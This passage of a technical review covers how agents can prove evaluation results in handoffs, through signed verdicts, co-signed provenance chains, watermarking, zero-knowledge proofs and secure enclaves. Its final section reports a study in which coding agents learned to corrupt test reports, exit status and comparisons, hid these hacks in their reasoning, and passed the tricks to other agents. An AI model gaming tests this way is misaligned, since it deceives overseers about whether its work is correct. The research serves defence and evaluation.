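      "artefact": "sha256:1be8...94",
      "verdict": "sha256:e5d6...c8",
      "status": "verified",
      "passed": 40,
      "total": 40
    },
    {
      "artefact": "sha256:60f2...5d",
      "verdict": null,
      "status": "unverified"
    }
  ],
  "result": 0.62
}
```

B signs this record itself, so it is not a verdict from an independent evaluator. But B can attach the two original verdicts, and C can check them, apply the rule and see whether it also gets 0.62. C can also apply another rule, such as rejecting any service with an unverified part. Laws and colleagues use similar references when one message combines several agents' results. The message lists the sender and digest of every message it builds on, so an auditor can reconstruct how the results came together.

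The digests also prevent double counting. If another agent sends C a report on the same billing library, C might mistake it for independent confirmation. But if both reports refer to the verdict with the digest `77ab...03`, C can see that the test service ran the tests only once.

The `status` field matters because agents often shorten what they pass on. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* finds that summaries and stored notes can drop the remark that a claim is unverified, so agents should pass the status as structured data attached to the claim.

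Structured handoffs also need a signature if someone may tamper with the message. When a relay rewrote a requirement in experiments by Chen and colleagues, structured but unsigned handoffs with Qwen3-8B led to unsafe decisions in 91.7% of runs, the same share as free text. Signed lists prevented these decisions. However, the signature could only reveal the tampering, not restore the original requirement, so the system stopped in 97.9% of runs and never reached a correct decision.

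### Who released the work and who delegated it

Verdicts describe the quality of work. When several companies contribute to that work, C may also need to know which company released a file and on whose behalf. This matters most after an incident, when investigators have to decide which company's access to revoke. Liu and Yu propose separate evidence for each question.

For the first, they use an output receipt. The company that runs an agent, which they call the deployer, also runs the software around it, called the runtime. The runtime computes the digest of each output and signs it together with identifiers, creation and expiry times, a nonce and a reference to the previous record. The agent has no access to the signing key and cannot fill in the signed fields. If B later denies having released a certain version of the invoicing service, C can compare the file's digest with the one in B's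 receipt.

For the second question, each record has to show where it belongs in the chain. When A hands the library to B, A's record is the parent and B's is the child. Signing each record separately is not enough, because in a chain from A through B to C, someone could remove B's record and the other signatures would remain valid. Liu and Yu compare three ways of linking the records.

In a signed linked list, the child's record contains the digest of its parent:

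prev_hash = SHA256(parent record)

The child's company signs the whole record. If someone removes B's record, the digest in C's record no longer matches the record before it. Each record also contains its depth (its position in the chain), so a checker can tell if someone cuts off the beginning.

The Merkle variant replaces the parent's digest with the root of a hash tree over all records so far, and again only the child's company signs. A checker could use the root to confirm one ancestor without reading the whole chain, as with the inclusion proofs in Proof-Carrying Messages.

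The co-signed graph requires both companies to sign a link between them. It is a directed acyclic graph, in which links may branch but never form a loop. A and B both sign the same text τ:

τ = (label, SHA256(A's record), B's record without signatures)

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. B's record includes the digest of its output, its expiry date and its nonce, so A approves one specific link. B then signs the finished record again. For links within one company, that company's signature is enough.

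#### A thief with B's key

Suppose a thief steals B's signing key and wants to pass off a malicious invoicing service as work that A's well-known company delegated to B. With the linked list, the thief proceeds as follows:

1. The thief takes any genuine record from A that others can see.
2. The thief computes its digest, which requires no key.
3. The thief writes a new record in B's name, with this digest as `prev_hash`, the next depth number and the digest of the malicious service.
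4. The thief signs the record with B's key.

C's checker finds a valid signature from B, a correct digest of a genuine record from A, and the right depth. The cryptography works as intended, but the format does not require A's consent, so the checker accepts a link that A never approved.

The Merkle variant adds only one calculation for the thief, who computes the root over A's visible records and the new record, then signs with B's key. C's checker recomputes the same root and accepts.

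With the co-signed graph, the thief can produce B's signature on τ but not A's. An old signature from A does not help, because it covers a different τ with another output digest and nonce. The thief would have to forge A's signature, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. This protection depends on A examining requests before co-signing them, because if A's software signs any request made with B's key, it will sign the thief's requests too.

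Liu and Yu also consider other thefts:

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Link a new record to any record of A's | Succeeds | Fails |
| A's | Rewrite A's record after B's record refers to it | Fails | Fails |
| One company's | Rewrite that company's own latest records | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A's and B's | Forge a link between A and B | Succeeds | Succeeds |

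The second attempt fails because B's record still contains the digest of A's original. The last records in a chain lack this protection because no other company has referred to them yet.

#### Cost and testing

Checking the links took 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These differences hardly matter compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer.

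To measure a whole task, Liu and Yu ran a parent's signing service, a child agent and a tool server as separate processes on one computer. The parent found the child through A2A, the child called the tool, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the output. Over 30 tasks, the average time was 813.1 milliseconds with the co-signed graph and 770.8 without any evidence, a difference of 5.5%. The model accounted for 681.3 of the 813.1 milliseconds. All 30 tasks passed verification. The linked list averaged 826.2 milliseconds although it requires less work, so part of these differences is probably noise. In a separate trial, the researchers forged a link using only the child's key. The forged link passed verification in the linked list but failed in the co-signed graph.

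They also placed two signing services and a coordinator on three Amazon cloud machines in separate availability zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed verification. The evidence took an average of 3.651 milliseconds to create and 5.015 milliseconds to verify. The system rejected a replay, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and it created no link when the parent refused to sign. The timings exclude encrypted connections, key-management services and the language model. The researchers controlled all the machines in both experiments, so neither shows how the design works between companies with their own networks and approval procedures.

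In another test, the checkers rejected all 27,000 records and chains that Liu and Yu had manipulated. They treat this as evidence that they programmed the checks correctly, not as a measure of how hard the design is to break.

The co-signed graph also requires A to be online when B creates the link. If A refuses or does not answer in time, the delegation fails. Liu and Yu therefore suggest using the linked list within one company and the co-signed graph between companies.

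#### What the records leave out

Two companies that collude can invent a link between them, as the last row of the table shows. Liu and Yu also assume an honest runtime and a registry that admits only approved companies. If anyone could register, an attacker could create a new company instead of stealing a key. In the prototype, receivers do not share their lists of used nonces or verify the order of streamed output.

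The receipts also do not show whether an output is harmful or whether the billing tests passed, so C still needs verdicts on the work itself.

Investigators can use signed records to look for bad content afterwards. Laws and colleagues found that a single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail in systems without signed records. Signatures alone do not stop an agent from returning a wrong answer, so the researchers' auditor first verifies the signatures and links, then gives a language model a summary of each step and asks it to name the culprit. The auditor identified the responsible agent in 98% of attacks. The language model works on the assumption that an attack took place, so this figure does not show how often it would blame an honest agent after an ordinary failure. Laws and colleagues also assume that malicious agents do not collude.

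Signed records can settle one kind of dispute without a model. If B sends C and another agent different versions of the same step, each receiver sees a valid message. Once an auditor has both messages, their signatures prove that B sent conflicting versions, unless someone stole B's key.

### Signed histories in Dapr

Developers can already use some of these methods in Dapr (Distributed Application Runtime), software that runs workflows and AI agents across several services. Dapr 1.18 added history signing, history propagation and workflow attestation, as described in *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026) from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project.

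Dapr runs a helper program, called a sidecar, beside each application. According to Dapr's *Workflow history signing*, the sidecar signs every event in a workflow's history with its own identity, and Dapr verifies the chain of signatures each time it loads the workflow. Techzine explains that the other two features carry this history across services and let the receiving step use it to make decisions. B could therefore give C a record of the steps that produced the invoicing service.

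Dapr's documentation still marks history signing as a preview feature. Signing detects later changes to the history. But the company that runs the workflow also runs the sidecar, so a signed history has the same weakness as other receipts from the sender's side.

### When only the text survives

All these designs fail if the records get lost, which happens easily when somebody copies an agent's report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of watermarking, Implicit Execution Tracing, that instead places the evidence of authorship in the wording.

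A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, according to a list of probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that determines a pattern of small shifts in those probabilities. Readers do not notice the shifts, but over many tokens the agent's choices match its own pattern more closely than other agents' patterns.

An auditor who holds all the keys scores how well each token *j* fits the pattern of each agent *a*. The auditor then averages the scores *x_j*(*a*) over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

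*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x_j*(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. The program finds where one agent's text ends and another's begins by looking for lasting changes in the leading agent's margin.

In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, using the text alone, stayed below 33%. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from records of failed tasks and tried to find the agent responsible for each failure. Accuracy was at most 4% without the watermark and between 21% and 25% with it.

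Changing one character invalidates a signature, whereas the watermark survives moderate edits and fades as someone rewrites more of the text. However, the watermark gives only a statistical estimate, and Nian and colleagues do not claim that it resists forgery or deliberate removal. The agents must also apply their keys when they write.

If B's report reaches C without records, the watermark might show that A wrote the section on testing. It could not show whether the tests passed, and the sentence "50 of 50 tests pass" alone has too few tokens for a reliable average.

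### Why trust does not pass from hop to hop

Even if C has checked B and B has checked A, C still needs to collect the original verdicts, because B may not have checked for the same things C would. B may have accepted 30 passes because it was planning a demonstration, or checked a version that A has since replaced. It may also have confirmed only that A was running approved software, which is not evidence about the billing tests.

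The same problem arises with secure hardware, which can sign a statement about the program it is running. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey such hardware for AI agents in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They explain that current schemes are designed mainly for two parties, with one verifier checking one protected program. But a request may pass from a user to an orchestrator, then to specialist agents and their tools, each on different hardware. No current architecture has a built-in way to combine the separate checks into one statement about the whole chain.

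Forough and colleagues say that whether the user can trust the last agent depends on exactly what each check established, the terms of the delegation, and whether anyone authorised the agents in between to vouch for others. A complete method would also have to handle outdated and revoked evidence. They know of no such method and consider this one of the more basic open problems in the field.

Long chains also accumulate errors. Suppose each of five companies relies on a signed statement from the one before, and each statement independently has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all five are correct is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A receiver that checks the evaluator's original verdict does not depend on those statements, however many companies have forwarded the verdict.

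SLSA, the specification for secure software builds, deliberately does not let levels pass along the chain. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a build level covers a single build and sets no requirements for the software it depends on. Otherwise, no supplier could reach a level until every earlier supplier had reached it too. Each supplier can therefore improve independently, but C learns nothing about A's library from a high level for B's service.

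C therefore needs a separate verdict for every part it relies on. For a service with hundreds of parts, C's operator could require original verdicts for the parts that handle money or customer data and accept B's signed statement for the rest. This works only if every agent in the chain forwards the original verdicts unchanged, including those it does not need.

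## Proving that the evaluation ran: zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A dishonest employee of the test service, or a thief with its key, can sign "50 of 50" without running any tests. Two techniques reduce how much B has to take on trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, B checks a mathematical argument instead of relying on the issuer's word. With secure hardware, a chip signs a record of the program that produced the result.

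### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, A could prove that its score is at least 45 without disclosing whether it is 45 or 50. An honest prover can prove a true statement, and a cheating prover has almost no chance of proving a false one.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small example of a Schnorr proof, in which A shows that it knows a secret number. The secret is *x* = 7, and the public value is *y* = 2^7 mod 23 = 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23.

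1. A picks a random number *w* = 3 and sends *a* = 2^3 mod 23 = 8.
2. B sends a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. A sends *z* = *w* + *ex* = 38, which it shortens to 5 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
4. B checks that 2^*z* equals *a* · *y*^*e* modulo 23. Both sides come to 9.

B never sees the 7 because the random *w* masks it. Without knowing *x*, A could pass step 4 only by guessing the challenge before sending *a*. B could find a secret this small by trying every possible value, so real systems use far larger numbers.

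A can also produce the proof without waiting for B. A computes the challenge itself, as a digest of the statement and *a*, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A cannot make the digest come out to a convenient value, and it can send the whole proof in one message.

### Proving that a score is at least 45

Gopalakrishna's system lets one agent prove facts about a number to another agent without revealing the number. In the original example, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order does not exceed a $10 million limit. The same method works for a test score. If B requires 45 passes out of 50 and A's library passed 47, A can prove that the library met the requirement without revealing the exact score.

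A first locks the score *v* into a commitment:

*C* = *vG* + *rH*

Here *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. A can't later pretend that *C* contained a different score. B subtracts 45*G* and obtains a commitment to *v* − 45, still without learning *v*:

*C* − 45*G* = (*v* − 45)*G* + *rH*

A now has to prove that *v* − 45 is not negative. In the simpler of Gopalakrishna's two implementations, A writes this difference in binary, commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference. With 47 passes the difference is 2, or 10 in binary, but with 31 passes it is −14, which no row of binary digits can represent, so A cannot complete the proof. The faster implementation uses Bulletproofs, a method that produces much shorter proofs of the same kind.

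#### Binding the proof to one request

Without further protection, A could reuse a proof from an earlier job. To prevent this, the gateway, a program that contains no language model, starts each request by issuing a nonce, a request number, the rule and its version, the names of both agents, the time, and a reference to the action, such as an order number. A has to include all of this in the digest that produces the challenge. If anyone presents the proof for another request or another pair of agents, the gateway computes a different challenge and the proof fails.

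For the billing library, the action reference would have to include the library's digest.

A must not choose the rule either, since it could register a trivial one such as "score ≥ 0" and prove that the score meets it. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs every rule, and the gateway checks the signature each time it uses the rule.

#### Attacks and costs

The system behaved as intended in all eleven of Gopalakrishna's adversarial experiments. It rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed under another nonce or rule version, and rules without the governance team's signature. It also detected an edited entry in the gateway's log. None of 2,000 randomised forgeries succeeded, although Gopalakrishna treats this as a check on the code, because the security rests on the published mathematics. Gopalakrishna also tested orders sent through A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard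 for connecting agents to tools. Over MCP, the system refused an order without a proof and one with a valid proof taken from a different order.

| Implementation | Size of number | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 8 bits | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Bulletproofs | 32 bits | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Digit by digit | 8 bits | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
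| Digit by digit | 32 bits | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |

A score out of 50 fits into 8 bits. Each row covers a single range check, but Gopalakrishna's limit rule needs two, so a complete proof probably takes somewhat more computation. In the 64-bit measurements, combining two range checks in one Bulletproof raised the verification time from 1.8 to 2.9 milliseconds.

### The source-integrity gap

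Suppose the library passed only 31 tests and an attacker controls A. The attacker commits to 47 instead of 31 and proves that 47 is at least 45. The proof is valid because the mathematics doesn't connect the committed number to a test run. Gopalakrishna describes this as a problem of source integrity and considers it a more serious limitation than the overhead of proving.

The preferred remedy is to create the proof where the data originate. The test service would commit to the score and sign the commitment, so A could not substitute another number. But B would again have to trust the test service and its key, because the zero-knowledge proof keeps the score private but does not replace the signature.

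If B needs only a yes or no, a signed `PASSED` under a policy requiring at least 45 passes also hides the exact score and is much simpler. A signed commitment is more useful when receivers have different thresholds, because A could prove "at least 45" to B and "at least 40" to C without asking the service for another verdict.

### Proving the computation that produced the score

A zero-knowledge proof can also cover the evaluation, so that nobody can make up its result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for neural networks, with a method that lets a developer prove that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on public data. In a handoff, this would help when the artefact is a model or when a model acts as the evaluator.

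Such proofs take a lot of computation for large models because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes with a system called zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested the same system on the smaller Llama-2-7B and reports 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. At 388 seconds per proof, a benchmark of 500 questions with one run each would take about 54 hours to prove.

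The time required may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the result for the 13-billion-parameter model, though the two systems use different settings.

Even a proof of the whole computation shows only that the score follows from the inputs. The proof will still verify if the benchmark's answer key is wrong or the developer trained the model on the questions, but the score will be meaningless.

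### How secure hardware identifies a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. The hardware also computes a digest of the software loaded at the start, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Another computer can then check the signed measurement, a process called remote attestation.

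*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) sets out the procedure for AI agents. For the billing library, it would work like this:

1. The test service loads a published test program into an enclave, and the hardware measures it.
2. The program receives the library, runs the 50 tests and records 31 passes.
3. The program computes a digest of the library and the result together. The hardware signs this digest along with the measurement.
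4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the one it expects. B then recomputes the digest from the library and result it received.

B's operator can compute the expected measurement from the published code and pin it as it would a public key. If an employee of the test service changes the program to print "50 of 50", the measurement changes and B rejects the result. Somebody still has to read the published program, because the hardware will sign the output of a bad test program too.

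The measurement must also cover everything that influences the score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to score grant applications. The measurement includes the model's weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template, and an independent party compares these with a public list of approved versions. If the measurement left out the prompt, the operator could add "give every application full marks" to it without anyone noticing.

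A language model may score the same report differently each time. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) states that its attestation ties one outcome to one state of the machine, but does not show that this outcome was the only one the model could have produced. B therefore still needs the rule of one verdict per nonce.

#### Using an enclave to close the source gap

Gopalakrishna combines the two techniques. A measured program in an enclave reads the number from its source, commits to it and produces the zero-knowledge proof. The attestation includes a digest of the commitment and the request, and the proof's challenge includes a digest of the attestation. Neither is valid without the other, so an attacker cannot pair a genuine attestation with a proof about a different number.

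Gopalakrishna tested this design with software that imitated the hardware's signature. The tests show that the steps fit together, but not how secure or fast the design would be on real chips. An enclave on Amazon's Nitro system has no network connection, so all data reach it through the host computer, which could change a score of 31 to 47. To prevent this, the program inside the enclave must open a connection that is encrypted all the way to the source. If the source holds a false score, the enclave will still attest to it.

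### Attestable Audits: running a benchmark in an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run safety benchmarks on AI models. Their design suits cases in which neither side will show its material to the other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them. The audit has four steps:

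1. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the tests in a sandbox, which prevents the model's code and the auditor's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
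4. The enclave publishes a single overall score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to digests of the model and the tests. It then shuts down.

Users can later send prompts to a second enclave, which loads the model only if its digest matches that of the audited model. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit score. An agent that receives the answer in a handoff can check the attestation to confirm that the audited model produced it.

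In the published pseudocode for the audit, the signed data contain the digests of the model and the tests but not the score, although according to the text the attestation binds all three. An implementation has to sign the score too, because otherwise anyone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

#### Overhead

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on CPUs.

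| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

In Schnabl and colleagues' measurements, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the same number of CPU cores without an enclave. They describe the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that is the ratio for CPUs without an enclave.

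Because memory was limited, the researchers also had to use a compressed version of the model, with each weight stored in 4 bits. Their system can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but the score is for the compressed model. The uncompressed model on the GPU was 7.5 percentage points more accurate, so a receiver should not treat the two scores as interchangeable.

Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protected mode lengthened response times by about 21% for Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, so larger models can run in protected mode.

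#### A pilot with a Gemini model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outside organisations evaluated a Gemini model inside Google Cloud's protected environment. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the test prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the private prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined, which develops software for such evaluations, had earlier run a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial tested an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

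Even with secure hardware, the evaluators still had to trust Google. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that cloud providers must protect the machines against physical attacks, and in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. The chip's manufacturer must also be trustworthy, and the chip's design sound. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including some that exploit side channels, which are traces such as timing or memory patterns that leak secrets. They suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that receivers can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one of the systems could then expose the model and the tests.

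### TRACE: a common record for attested agents

Attestations from Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips differ, so a receiver that works with many companies would need separate code for each type. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for putting this evidence into a common record. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August 2026 that it would take over the specification's governance from OPAQUE, a company that sells secure-computing software. The foundation lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as the developers, while the Technology Innovation Institute (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. The foundation also initially said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE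 later removed all mentions of the coalition.

The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for the specification's Python package, includes the following:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| `model` | Provider, name, version and digest of the weights |
| `runtime` | Type of chip and measurement of the software |
| `policy` | Digest of the rules for the agent, and whether the system enforced them |
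| `data_class` | Sensitivity of the data, such as "confidential" |
| `tool_transcript` | Digest of the record of tool calls, and their number |
| `build_provenance` | SLSA level and builder of the software |
| `appraisal` | An outside verifier's judgement of the evidence |
| `transparency` | Link to an entry in a public log |

TRACE reuses existing standards, including the RATS roles, SLSA provenance and SCITT logs. Version 0.1 supports secure hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. It is a developer preview, so its format may still change.

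B could use such a record to confirm which model and rules A ran under, but not whether the billing library works. The sample has no field for the library's digest or a test score. It contains the digest of the tool calls, so B could ask A for the full transcript, check it against that digest and look for the test run. B's checker must not treat the value `affirming` under `appraisal` as a passed test, because that value refers to the evidence about the system. Mboizi (2026) likewise notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE does not prove an agent's decisions correct, safe or lawful.

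The test service could issue a TRACE record for its own evaluator and attach it to the signed verdict. B would then have both the evaluator's score and evidence of how the evaluator ran.

### Comparison with an ordinary signature

| Method | Typical cost | Whom B still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed verdict | Under a millisecond to sign or check | The test service and everyone who can use its key |
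| Zero-knowledge proof about a score | A few milliseconds | Whoever supplied the score |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's run | Minutes to prove for large models, seconds to check | Whoever supplied the test data and answer key |
| Evaluation in an enclave | Up to about 30% longer response times on an H100 | The chip's manufacturer, the cloud provider and whoever approved the test program |

If B already trusts the test service, an ordinary signature is usually enough. An enclave is worth the extra work when the service has a reason to cheat, or when the model and the tests must stay hidden from each other's owners. A zero-knowledge proof of a score is mainly useful when the score is confidential, and only if someone other than A vouches for it. A proof of the model's run doesn't require trusting the chip's manufacturer, as an enclave does, but for large models such proofs are still too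 slow for routine handoffs.

None of these methods shows that the tests were good. If the tests left out refunds, or if A had written the library to recognise the test inputs, an enclave would still attest a genuine score of 50, and all of B's checks would succeed.

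## A real pass from a fooled evaluator, and how it spreads

A library that fools its evaluator can do damage beyond its own false score. Agents often model their work on earlier work, so an agent that reads a passing submission may copy the trick that made it pass.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University let coding agents learn to cheat a test program, then measured how often other agents picked up the cheating.

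### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

The agents wrote Python programs for difficult programming-contest problems. Each submission consisted of a main program and any extra files the agent chose to add. The default evaluator, which Hu and colleagues call leaky, ran up to ten pytest tests on it. The submitted code ran inside the test program, which also loaded the extra files, so a submission could interfere with its own test. The study covers three such bypasses:

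| What the submission corrupts | Effect |
|---|---|
| Exit status | The test program stops early and signals success before it records a failure |
| Comparison | A wrong answer counts as equal to the expected one |
| Test report | Failed tests appear in the report as passes |

The strict evaluator runs the solution in an isolated process without pytest, gives it the same inputs, and compares its answers with the expected ones as plain text. A program that stops early fails because it returns no answer. An answer rigged to equal everything fails because its text doesn't match, and there is no test report to alter. The researchers used the strict evaluator only for auditing, so the agents worked entirely with the leaky evaluator's results.

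A submission *s* with test cases *C* counts as a confirmed hack, written RH(*s*, *C*) = 1, if it meets three conditions:

RH(*s*, *C*) = 1 exactly when *D*(*s*) ≠ ∅, *E*_leaky(*s*, *C*) = 1 and *E*_strict(*s*, *C*) = 0

*D*(*s*) is the set of bypasses that a detector finds in the code, and 1 and 0 stand for pass and fail. Confirming a hack requires both a detected bypass and a disagreement between the evaluators, because a bypass may never run, or the program may solve the problem anyway. The strict evaluator may also reject a program for an unrelated reason. The researchers read 400 confirmed hacks by hand and found that all were real.

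The definition leaves out other ways of cheating. A program that contains the expected answers to the test inputs passes both evaluators, and some of the agents learned to write such programs. The rates below may therefore understate false passes.

### How the first agents learned to cheat

Hu and colleagues trained four small open models in three stages. They first trained the models on about 47,000 synthetic documents about the testing environment, which mentioned the bypasses and called them misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction-following training. Finally, the models attempted 1,461 contest problems under reinforcement learning, which strengthened whatever behavior led to a pass from the leaky evaluator. All four models learned to cheat in this last stage, although its instructions did not mention cheating.

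The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their hacks. The two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their confirmed hacks in their reasoning, and the Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised nearly all of theirs. In a separate version of the experiment, where the instructions described the bypasses and forbade them, the models took longer to start cheating and cheated somewhat less, but did not stop.

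The later experiments used two of the trained models as sources. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly corrupted the test report, and Gemma-3-12B mainly corrupted the exit status.

### Copying from a teammate

In the simplest experiment, a clean agent saw three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions before it wrote its own solution to a different problem. A note stated that each example had passed the automated grader. The agent had one attempt and received no feedback. The researchers tested 14 models on 163 new problems, three times each. This table shows the share of submissions that were confirmed hacks for five of them:

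| Receiving model | 3 examples from Qwen | 5 from Qwen | 10 from Qwen | 10 from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sources to how the code looks. A file that changes test reports looks like ordinary test code that a team might reuse, while a command to stop early has no obvious connection to the problem.

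Copying a bypass takes both the skill to reproduce it and the willingness to use it. Most of the open models stayed near zero, perhaps because they could not recognise or reproduce the bypass. GPT-5.5 is a strong model, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain its low rate. The rate fell sharply from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5, so rates can change a lot within one model family, and these figures are a poor guide to newer models.

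The cheating sources were necessary for the effect. When the examples came from models given only the document training or only the reinforcement learning, no receiving model exceeded 2.1%. The experiment does not show how much the note about passing contributed, because every example came with it.

### Feedback, shared memory and plans

GPT-5.5 did worse when it could try again. In a second experiment, an agent whose first attempt failed saw the test program's error output and could revise its code for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced at least one confirmed hack in 24.9% of these cases. The rate was 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had copied the bypass in only 3.8% of its single attempts, and 44.4% for Claude Opus 5. These figures cover only problems on which the first attempt failed, so they can't be compared directly with the table above.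 But they show that an operator who inspects only first attempts can miss much of the copying.

Bypasses also spread through shared memory. A source agent and a clean agent solved the same series of 12 problems, and after each one the system stored both agents' submissions and results where the clean agent could read them. With Qwen as the source, 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, as were 14.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 11.1% of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.5 produced none.

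Finally, the sources worked as planners, although they had trained only as coders. They described an approach in words, and a clean agent wrote the code. The Qwen source proposed corrupting the test report in 68.1% of its plans. The Gemma source proposed a bypass in about 31% of its plans and presented nearly a third of those bypasses as legitimate steps.

Given one attempt per problem and a plan from the Qwen source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced confirmed hacks for 10.2% of problems and Claude Opus 4.7 for 6.4%. Neither produced any with a clean planner. Claude Opus 4.7 was far more likely to copy code than to follow a bad plan, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who tests an agent against bad code therefore learns little about how it handles bad plans. Signed verdicts do not help against bad plans, because a plan contains no score for B's checker to verify.

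### Longer chains

Hu and colleagues also built chains of six clean agents that worked one after another. The first agent saw passing submissions from a source, and each later agent saw only the passing submissions of the agent before it. All six used the same model.

On the full set of problems, correct solutions usually diluted the hacks from one agent to the next. The researchers then selected problems that the clean model had solved in at most four of eight attempts. On these, several chains still contained hacks long after the source had left. The share of hacks grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the Gemma source.

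Later agents also placed the early exit inside otherwise normal code and added comments defending it. Justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, according to Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of these comments.

Examples from the sixth Gemini agent led models to cheat more often than examples from the original Gemma source. Qwen3-235B cheated in 87.1% of its submissions when given ten examples from the sixth agent, compared with 15.6% when given ten from the Gemma source. The same switch raised the rate from 14.7% to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18.6% to 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the agents in the chain had been trained to cheat.

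### The propagation factor

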